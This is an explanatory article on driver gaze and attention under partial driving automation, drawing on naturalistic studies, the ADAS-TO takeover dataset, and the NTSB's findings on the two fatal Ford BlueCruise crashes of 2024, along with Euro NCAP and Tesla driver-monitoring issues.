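Looming is the growth of an object's image in the eye as the object gets closer. A vehicle of width W at distance R has a visual angle of roughly W/R, which grows at roughly W × c/R² when the closing speed is c. Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives c/R, the inverse time to collision that the Leeds researchers used to measure urgency.

People looking straight at a vehicle begin to detect looming at about 0.0036 radians (0.2 degrees) per second, according to earlier road experiments summarised in *Drivers anticipate lead-vehicle conflicts during automated longitudinal control* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2016). The threshold rises as their gaze moves further from the vehicle.

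Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 30 metres apart, and the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide. It brakes hard, at 6 m/s², just as the driver behind looks down for 1.5 seconds. When the driver looks up, the gap is 23 metres, the closing speed is 9 m/s and the image of the car ahead is growing by 1.7 degrees per second, about eight times the threshold. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² one second after looking up, the cars still collide, at a closing speed of about 48 km/h.

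A driver who had kept looking ahead could have detected the looming after about 0.3 seconds, braked a second later and stopped 10 metres short. Checking the road just before looking down would not have helped, because there was no looming to see yet.

The outcome changes if the car ahead brakes more gently or the gap is longer:

| Starting gap | Braking ahead | Glance away | When the driver looks up | Outcome |
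|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 6 m/s² | 1.5 s | 23 m gap, closing at 9 m/s | Crash |
| 30 m | 2 m/s² | 3 s | 21 m gap, closing at 6 m/s | 9 m to spare |
| 60 m | 6 m/s² | 1.5 s | 53 m gap, closing at 9 m/s | 7 m to spare |

If the vehicle ahead brakes gently, a glance twice as long does no harm. At this speed, a car takes just over 2 seconds to cover a 60-metre gap, and in the SHRP 2 data, drivers who began their last glance more than 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead almost never crashed. But drivers often followed more closely than that, and did not seem to leave much more room when they looked away.

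The one-second response is a simplification. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) discusses evidence that drivers can respond to unexpected events within a second if the situation is urgent enough, and more slowly if it is not. The SHRP 2 drivers also reacted faster when looming was stronger, and did not react while inverse time to collision was below about 0.2 per second.

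### Eyes that return before the warning

Adaptive cruise control can make the same glance less dangerous. It tends to keep a longer gap than drivers choose, and it starts to slow the car while the driver is still looking away. Its braking is usually limited to about 3 m/s², but if the following car in the example had begun braking at that rate half a second after the lead car, the driver who looked down for 1.5 seconds would have stopped about a metre short of the car ahead.

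The braking may also prompt the driver to look up. Morando and colleagues examined 125 forward collision warnings that 43 Volvo employees received in everyday driving around Gothenburg while using adaptive cruise control. In 87 cases the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. The other 38 warnings were false, with no vehicle or other threat present. Morando coded where the drivers were looking, frame by frame, from 10 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after.

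Before the real warnings, drivers looked at the road about 78% of the time. In the last two seconds, the share rose from 80.7% to 95.4%, so the driver was still looking elsewhere in only about four of the 87 cases when the warning sounded. Before the false warnings, the share stayed around 78%. It rose to 97% only after the warning.

The false warnings are a useful comparison because they involved the same kinds of drivers, cars and warning sounds, but nothing on the road was changing. Something about a real conflict must have drawn the drivers' eyes back.

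Morando and colleagues think it was mainly the car's own deceleration that drew drivers' gaze back to the road before the warning. On average, the deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², about the smallest that people can feel, between 2.5 and 2 seconds before the warning, just as gaze began to return. A driver looking slightly to one side of the vehicle ahead could not have detected its looming until about 1 second before the warning. That vehicle's brake lights typically came on about 2 seconds before the warning, so they may have helped too, although people notice brake lights poorly in daylight unless they are looking ahead.

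Once drivers had looked up, looming (the growth of an object's image as it gets closer) probably kept their eyes on the road. Drivers in a fixed simulator cannot feel the car slow down, so some simulator experiments may have lacked the cue that works best in a real car.

The study has an important selection bias because its sample leaves out hazards that the car missed. A real warning could enter the sample only if the car had detected the vehicle ahead, and adaptive cruise control relies on the same detection to slow the car. The drivers were also still steering, one person coded all the video, and the events were warnings rather than crashes.

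It is also unclear why these drivers waited for a warning if they had already seen the problem. Morando and colleagues suggest that they trusted the car to cope, expected the vehicle ahead to speed up again, or did not want to have to switch the system back on after braking. The Volvo test-track drivers who watched an obstacle approach may have waited for similar reasons.

### The case for selective glancing

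These findings support a fairly optimistic account of why people look away from the road more when the car helps to drive. Morando's doctoral thesis, *Drivers' response to attentional demand in automated driving* (2019), distinguishes between eyes off the *path* and eyes off the *threat*. Drivers looked at the road about 77% of the time with adaptive cruise control, compared with about 85% in manual driving. If they look away more only when the gap is stable, and look back as soon as the car slows, then less time watching the road need not mean more crashes.

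In the 20 seconds around the real warnings, about four-fifths of off-road gaze went to the instrument display, the mirrors, the side windows or parts of the windscreen away from the direction of travel, so most of it was arguably part of driving.

Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, tested whether drivers also adjust their gaze to the situation in ordinary driving. They used an eye tracker in Volvo cars to compare manual driving with driving on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping aid, which helps with steering. Drivers looked at the road less with the assistance on, less on an open road than when following another vehicle, and less in daylight than at night. With or without assistance, they were evidently adjusting to how much there was to watch.

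A companion analysis, *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020), focused on periods when drivers repeatedly switched their gaze between the road and something else. Each period had at least three glances away, and no look at the road between them lasted more than 3 seconds. The 16 drivers produced 1,770 such periods, all in daylight on open roads.

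| During gaze switching | Manual | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical glance away (median) | 0.83 s | 0.85 s |
| Time looking at the road | 49% | 48% |
| Typical length of the period (median) | 7.4 s | 7.6 s |

The two columns are almost identical. Assistance hardly changed how drivers switched their gaze back and forth once they had begun. But because the researchers selected these periods by their pattern of glances, the table cannot show whether assistance made them more frequent. Only two drivers contributed to both columns, so differences between drivers could be hiding a real effect.

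Drivers may also behave differently when a car takes over more of the steering than lane keeping aid does.

### Hazards that give little warning

Selective glancing depends on a cue that reaches the driver in time. The driver feels the car brake when adaptive cruise control detects a slowing vehicle, but if the automation does not respond to a stationary vehicle, the car holds its speed and a driver who is looking down feels nothing unusual.

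Looming also becomes detectable late. At 100 km/h, a driver looking straight ahead can detect the looming of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide from about 118 metres away. A driver who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 76 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of roughly 1.5 seconds. For a driver looking slightly to one side, the detection distance falls to about 90 metres and the margin to half a second. A driver looking at a phone in their lap may have no margin.

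The thresholds come from alert drivers on an empty road, so the real margins are probably smaller. However, a driver might recognise a stopped car by its hazard lights well before detecting any looming, provided they are looking ahead. The cars in the two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024 hit stationary vehicles.

Other silent failures create the same difficulty, since a slow drift across a lane line may be too gentle to feel. Morando and colleagues acknowledge that drivers respond poorly to failures without an alert, but they argue that such failures are rare in real cars. Rare failures cause fewer crashes, but they also give drivers little chance to learn that the usual cues can be missing.

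Selective glancing is therefore a good explanation of why drivers cope with hazards that their car has detected. But partial automation most needs a supervisor for hazards the car has not detected, and there is little evidence that selective glancing helps drivers cope with those.

### Thousands of takeovers without gaze

ADAS-TO, the dataset of driving logs that Wang and Zhou analysed, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each 20-second clip combines video of the road with the car's speed, the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and the state of the automation. Most of the cars used their manufacturer's system, and the rest used openpilot, an open-source alternative. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another vehicle.

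Drivers acted before the system disengaged in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 2 metres. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so the driver's input will often come just before the disengagement, however late the driver noticed the problem. The order of the two events is therefore weak evidence that drivers were watching and stepped in early.

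Safety margins often kept falling after drivers took over. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

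Time to collision can keep falling even when a driver responds well, because braking takes a moment to build up. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 25 metres ahead has a time to collision of 5 seconds, which starts to rise only once the car is slowing by at least 1 m/s² more than the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these closing conflicts resolved within five seconds. Because the danger can continue after the driver takes over, a study that stops measuring at disengagement will miss some of the most dangerous moments.

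Drivers appear to have been responding to the road. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to estimate how much looming would have occurred before the takeover if a person had been braking. For every 0.01 per second of looming above that estimate, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than they would have, although including this excess looming improved the prediction of disengagements only slightly.

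The dataset also includes possible silent failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand, and 323 involved the car rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. The logs do not include the manufacturers' internal data, so it is not certain that the automation failed to detect the vehicle.

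The dataset includes only takeovers, so the fact that drivers took over in all 97 cases is not evidence that they were supervising well. A driver who looked down and never intervened would normally be missing from it. The clips show how urgent the situation was and how the driver responded. Because they contain no gaze data, they can't show whether the late responders had been looking away, or whether the others looked up because they felt the car slow.

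### The missing Level 2 crashes

A proper test of selective glancing would need records of where drivers were looking in Level 2 crashes and during uneventful Level 2 driving by the same people. No published field dataset appears to include even one such crash. Wang and Zhou compare their dataset with other major sources and describe none that links gaze to Level 2 crashes. Studies that record gaze around disengagements mostly cover uneventful ones, such as the 290 non-critical cases in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*.

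Crashes are rare enough to explain much of the gap. The SHRP 2 researchers found about 45 rear-end crashes in roughly 10 to 15 million miles of driving, or very roughly one every quarter of a million miles. Wang and Zhou's comparison lists 511,000 miles for MIT's long-running study of cars with partial automation. At the SHRP 2 rate, those miles would include about two rear-end crashes, even if the automation had been on the whole time. Matching the SHRP 2 sample would take at least 10 million miles of Level 2 driving with a camera on the driver's face, and more if the automation prevents some of the crashes.

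## The two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Crash investigations provide a little of the evidence that field studies lack. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using Level 2 automation hit stationary vehicles on American motorways about a week apart, killing three people. Both cars tracked the driver's gaze with a camera and stored data from the last five seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered the data and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). One driver had looked at a screen for most of those five seconds, while the other, according to her car's data, had watched the road throughout.

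### How BlueCruise checks the driver's gaze

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph. A camera on top of the steering column estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster or the centre screen. The system classes the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windscreen zone.

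A driver who looks away from the windscreen for 5 continuous seconds gets an alert. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, a message appears there first, and a chime follows 3 seconds later. A driver looking anywhere else gets the message and the chime together. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or stops.

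Looking at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds restarts the 5-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking away without getting an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

Supervision was also essential because, above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention it. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still have acted, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to recognise a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed.

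Both Fords were travelling at over 70 mph in the dark. They held their speed until impact and gave no warning in time to help, so these were silent failures. Braking seems to draw drivers' eyes back to the road when cruise control responds to a slowing vehicle, but these drivers felt none.

### San Antonio: the last five seconds

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. He hit it without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

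The camera system recorded his gaze five times a second:

| Where he looked | Duration | Distance travelled | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s | 47 m | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 120 m |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s | 53 m | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 53 m |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s | 33 m | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 7 m |

He looked at the screen for 4.0 of the 5 seconds, while the car travelled about 134 metres. (An earlier passage in the NTSB's report puts his time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds, but this sequence adds up to 1 second.)

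Each of his looks at the screen was shorter than 2 seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices, but together they left him only a fifth of the time to watch the road. The assisted drivers in Morando and colleagues' study of gaze switching typically took shorter looks away and watched the road for about half the time.

He could probably have stopped in time only by responding to his first look at the road. The NTSB considers looming the main cue that the Honda was stationary. At the detection threshold used in the earlier worked examples, a driver looking straight ahead at this speed could detect the looming of a car 1.8 metres wide from about 129 metres. Stopping would take about 103 metres, assuming one second to respond and then hard braking at 8 m/s². The first look began at 120 metres and ended at 107, so he had 0.4 seconds to notice that the Honda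 was not moving. If he had responded to the second look with the same delay and braking, he would still have hit the Honda at about 63 mph.

People often miss rare hazards in such short looks. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

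The same calculation suggests that the crash was harder to avoid than a 12-second view implies. A driver who watched the road throughout but relied on looming alone would have had only about 0.8 seconds to spare. The NTSB's conclusion that the driver had adequate opportunity to respond still seems right, because at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and changing lanes takes less room than stopping. A driver ahead of the Ford did change lanes in time, although she narrowly missed the Honda and did not remember seeing any lights on it.

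### The half minute before impact

The car also alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact because he was looking away. Each alert meant he had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, or 8 seconds if he had been looking at the instrument cluster. The NTSB adds these two periods to the final 4 seconds and estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

This estimate is too high for a strict 30-second window, because most of the look that triggered the first alert came before the window began. Counting only the time inside the window gives 10 to 13 seconds. The true total could be higher, because there is no record of where he was looking for another 16 to 19 seconds.

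When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver must have looked up at least briefly soon afterwards, because the system no longer classed him as distracted in the last five seconds before the crash. But at that distance, the Honda's image was growing at only about a quarter of the minimum rate that people can detect. A quick look would have shown him a car ahead, but not that it was stationary. An alert that a driver can clear with a quick look therefore gives little protection against hitting a stationary car that is still far ahead when the alert sounds.

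During the last five seconds, the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. His longest glance away lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the limit, and the timer restarted each time he looked up. The system worked as Ford had designed it, but the NTSB objects to the design because it evaluated each glance separately and did not account for how they added up.

### Applying Euro NCAP's rule to the same drive

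Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also tests for what it calls short distraction, repeated brief looks away that together reduce a driver's awareness. According to the NTSB, the system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks ahead for 2 seconds.

The driver never looked ahead for 2 seconds in the last five, so nothing in that period would have reset the count. Whether he did so earlier is unknown, and the result depends on it:

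| Last look ahead of at least 2 seconds | When his recorded time away reaches 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Before both long looks away | 8 to 14 s before impact |
| Between the two long looks away | 2.6 s before impact, or not at all |
| After the second alert | Not at all |

In the first case, the rule would have triggered an alert at the same moment as Ford's second alert or up to 6 seconds earlier. In the second, any alert would have come too late for the driver to stop. In the third, the driver would have received no alert for accumulated glances, even though he spent 80% of the last five seconds looking at a screen. The table counts only recorded time away, so the real totals could have reached the 10-second mark sooner.

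Euro NCAP's limit for a single long look away would more certainly have made a difference, because it requires an alert after 3 seconds instead of 5. The look away that triggered Ford's second alert began 13 or 16 seconds before impact, so a 3-second limit would have produced an audible alert 10 or 13 seconds before impact, 2 or 5 seconds earlier than Ford's.

It is less clear whether an earlier alert would have prevented the crash. The driver had already received two alerts, and within 3 seconds of the second alert he was again looking mostly at the screen. The record supports the NTSB's general point that a system should add up short glances, but it does not show that Euro NCAP's version of the rule would have saved the Honda's driver.

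Euro NCAP's rule also allows a lot of inattention. Suppose a driver looks away three times for 2.9 seconds and once for 1.2 seconds, with 0.2 seconds on the road between these looks, and then looks ahead for 2 seconds. The time away totals 9.9 seconds, just under the limit, and the 2-second look ahead resets the count. A driver who repeated this pattern would be looking away 79% of the time. Few people would do this deliberately, but the amount of inattention the rule allows depends heavily on how long a driver must look ahead to reset the count.

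### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with BlueCruise on. The car was travelling at about 72 mph where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking or steering. Both other drivers died. One was standing beside the Elantra, and the other was getting out of it.

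The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph taken by the camera two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a dark, rectangular object that resembles a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

The system estimates the direction of a driver's gaze, but not the distance to what they are looking at. A phone held above the wheel lies in the same direction as the windscreen behind it. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is outside its view.

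In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site. They adjusted the seat, the steering wheel and a volunteer's posture to match the photograph, then asked him to look at various points with and without a phone in his hands. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classed his gaze as at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly classed his gaze as off the road. It was mostly correct when he looked at markers just below the windscreen, so the fault was specific to objects in line with the road.

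The test shows that the driver could have been using a phone without getting an alert, but not that she was. Investigators never obtained the contents of her phone. Her phone records show six calls in the hour before the crash, none longer than 5 seconds and none in the last nine minutes, but they would not show her use of other apps. The test also used only one volunteer, who was 3 inches taller than the driver.

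Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car had alerted her for looking away, and 3 seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. The NTSB suggests she was holding the phone in a way that avoided further alerts. This fits the sequence, but her intention is hard to infer from one photograph, and she might have held the phone there because it was comfortable.

### Alcohol, speed and a swerving car

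The driver's alcohol use makes the gaze record harder to interpret. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. Another blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The available reports do not give that sample's collection time.

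Drivers can look straight at a hazard and fail to respond because they are drunk or, even when sober, because they expect the car to deal with it, as in the Volvo test-track experiments. The camera data would look much the same in either case, or if the driver in this crash was reading a phone. Based on the photograph, she was most likely looking at the phone, but nobody can say whether she would have reacted in time without it.

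Speed mattered too. Drivers on that stretch could see at least 160 metres ahead to where the Elantra stood. A driver who took one second to respond and then braked at 8 m/s² would have had nearly 6 seconds to spare at 45 mph but about 2 seconds at 72 mph, which a drunk driver could easily use up.

Her actual view may have been shorter. A Hyundai Genesis had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash, then lost control and hit the barriers. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors were tracking a moving vehicle that had already left the lane, probably the Genesis. If the Genesis had been directly ahead until then, the Ford driver's situation would have been much like that of the Volvo drivers when the car ahead swerved and revealed an obstacle. But the module that recorded this stored only the last 2 seconds before the crash, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis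 had changed lanes.

The NTSB also concludes that the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to act at 45 mph than at the higher speed it was traveling. The sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence, and the system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the car's optional speed-limit feature. Even with that feature on, drivers could set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, so this driver could still have been travelling at 65 mph. The NTSB lists Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. It attributes the crash mainly to alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from a phone.

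### Ford's reply and the missing comparison

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Noble, *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*). She called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and said Ford would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations. Ford also said that BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later require drivers to have automatic emergency braking switched on, one of the changes the NTSB wanted.

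The point about defects does not address the NTSB's main criticism, because a timer that restarts after 0.2 seconds can work as designed and still fail to detect a distracted driver. The point about alcohol applies much better to Philadelphia than to San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver had a very high blood alcohol level, which might explain why the Honda had stopped, but not why the Ford driver failed to respond to it.

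The NTSB blames overreliance on automation for both crashes, but its evidence is indirect. Its investigators did not interview either Ford driver. In the San Antonio case, the agency infers overreliance from the driver's behaviour and his familiarity with the car, which he had bought new and driven for nearly 12,000 miles. But people also crash while looking at navigation screens when they drive manually. To show that BlueCruise made him look away more, investigators would have needed a record of how much he looked at the screen when driving manually.

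There is also no comparison with drivers who did not crash. Thousands of BlueCruise drivers may have looked at the screen in the same way and arrived safely because nothing had stopped in their lane. The two cases show how gaze and a silent failure can combine to cause a fatal crash, but not how much a given pattern of glances raises the risk.

Crash reports to NHTSA do not fill the gap. Carmakers must report certain crashes in which Level 2 automation was on within the previous 30 seconds, but only if they learn about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35. Teslas send far more crash data to their manufacturer, so these numbers are weak evidence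 of which cars crash more.

The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that did include a comparison group. It found that Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 automation had no lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. This casts doubt on whether partial automation prevents crashes overall, but it doesn't show where the drivers were looking.

### From steering force to gaze

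The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a crash cushion, which absorbs the energy of an impact. The driver had been playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on. Tesla's system at the time assessed drivers' engagement by the force they applied to the steering wheel, so it could not detect that a driver was looking at a phone.

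Steering force is a poor measure of whether a driver is watching the road. Before a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB called for performance standards for driver monitoring.

Ford's camera was an improvement because it measured where the driver was looking. The Philadelphia crash suggests that a phone could defeat this method too.

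### Monitoring rules in late 2026

The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its report in March 2026, and none seems to have followed. The agency recommended that NHTSA require every new car with Level 2 automation to have a system that meets three conditions:

- It warns drivers whose short looks away add up over a longer period.
- It distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.
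- It gives its first and later alerts soon enough to keep time off the road short.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars but, unlike NHTSA, it has no enforcement power. NHTSA's investigation of the two crashes was still open when Noble reported on the recommendations. NHTSA has been studying driver monitoring and presented initial results in November 2025, but it had not proposed a rule.

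European law is stricter. The EU has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. These systems must monitor the driver's gaze and warn a distracted driver during both manual and partially automated driving.

Euro NCAP is a voluntary rating programme, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026), so a carmaker can legally sell a car that does badly in its tests. But carmakers want good ratings, and Euro NCAP gives its top ones only to cars that track the driver's eyes. It has tested camera-based monitoring since January 2023, according to Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné's *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*. The Fords that crashed were 2022 models, so it would be unfair to say that they failed a standard of their time.

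The latest edition of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) dates from July. The NTSB used the previous edition for its comparison. That edition also covers phones held against the steering wheel, in positions that the NTSB summarises as 9 to 11 o'clock and 1 to 3 o'clock. The driver in Philadelphia seems to have held her phone between these ranges, at the very top of the wheel, so a car could perhaps pass the test and still fail to detect a phone held there.

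### Sleeping Tesla drivers

A similar dispute in the United States concerns drivers whose eyes are closed. In September 2026, the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary to act on the misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, both of which require an attentive driver. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also asked whether NHTSA had checked how Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers wear sunglasses or hats.

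Tesla's system tracks the driver's eyes, head movements and steering. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners have defeated it with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", because it suggests using the automation when the driver is least able to supervise it. He asked for answers by 30 September. In late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still reported dozens of cases in the United States and Canada.

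The videos are much weaker evidence than the Ford data. Someone chose to film and post each one, some may be staged, and they don't show how common sleeping is. They also usually can't show what the car's camera detected or whether the driver had tampered with it. If the videos are genuine, though, they suggest that some drivers can keep their eyes closed for much longer than a monitoring system should allow.

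Popa reports that the Dutch regulator approved the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment, and that by September five other EU countries had accepted its certificate without doing their own tests. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how well the system detected drivers who were looking away or asleep.
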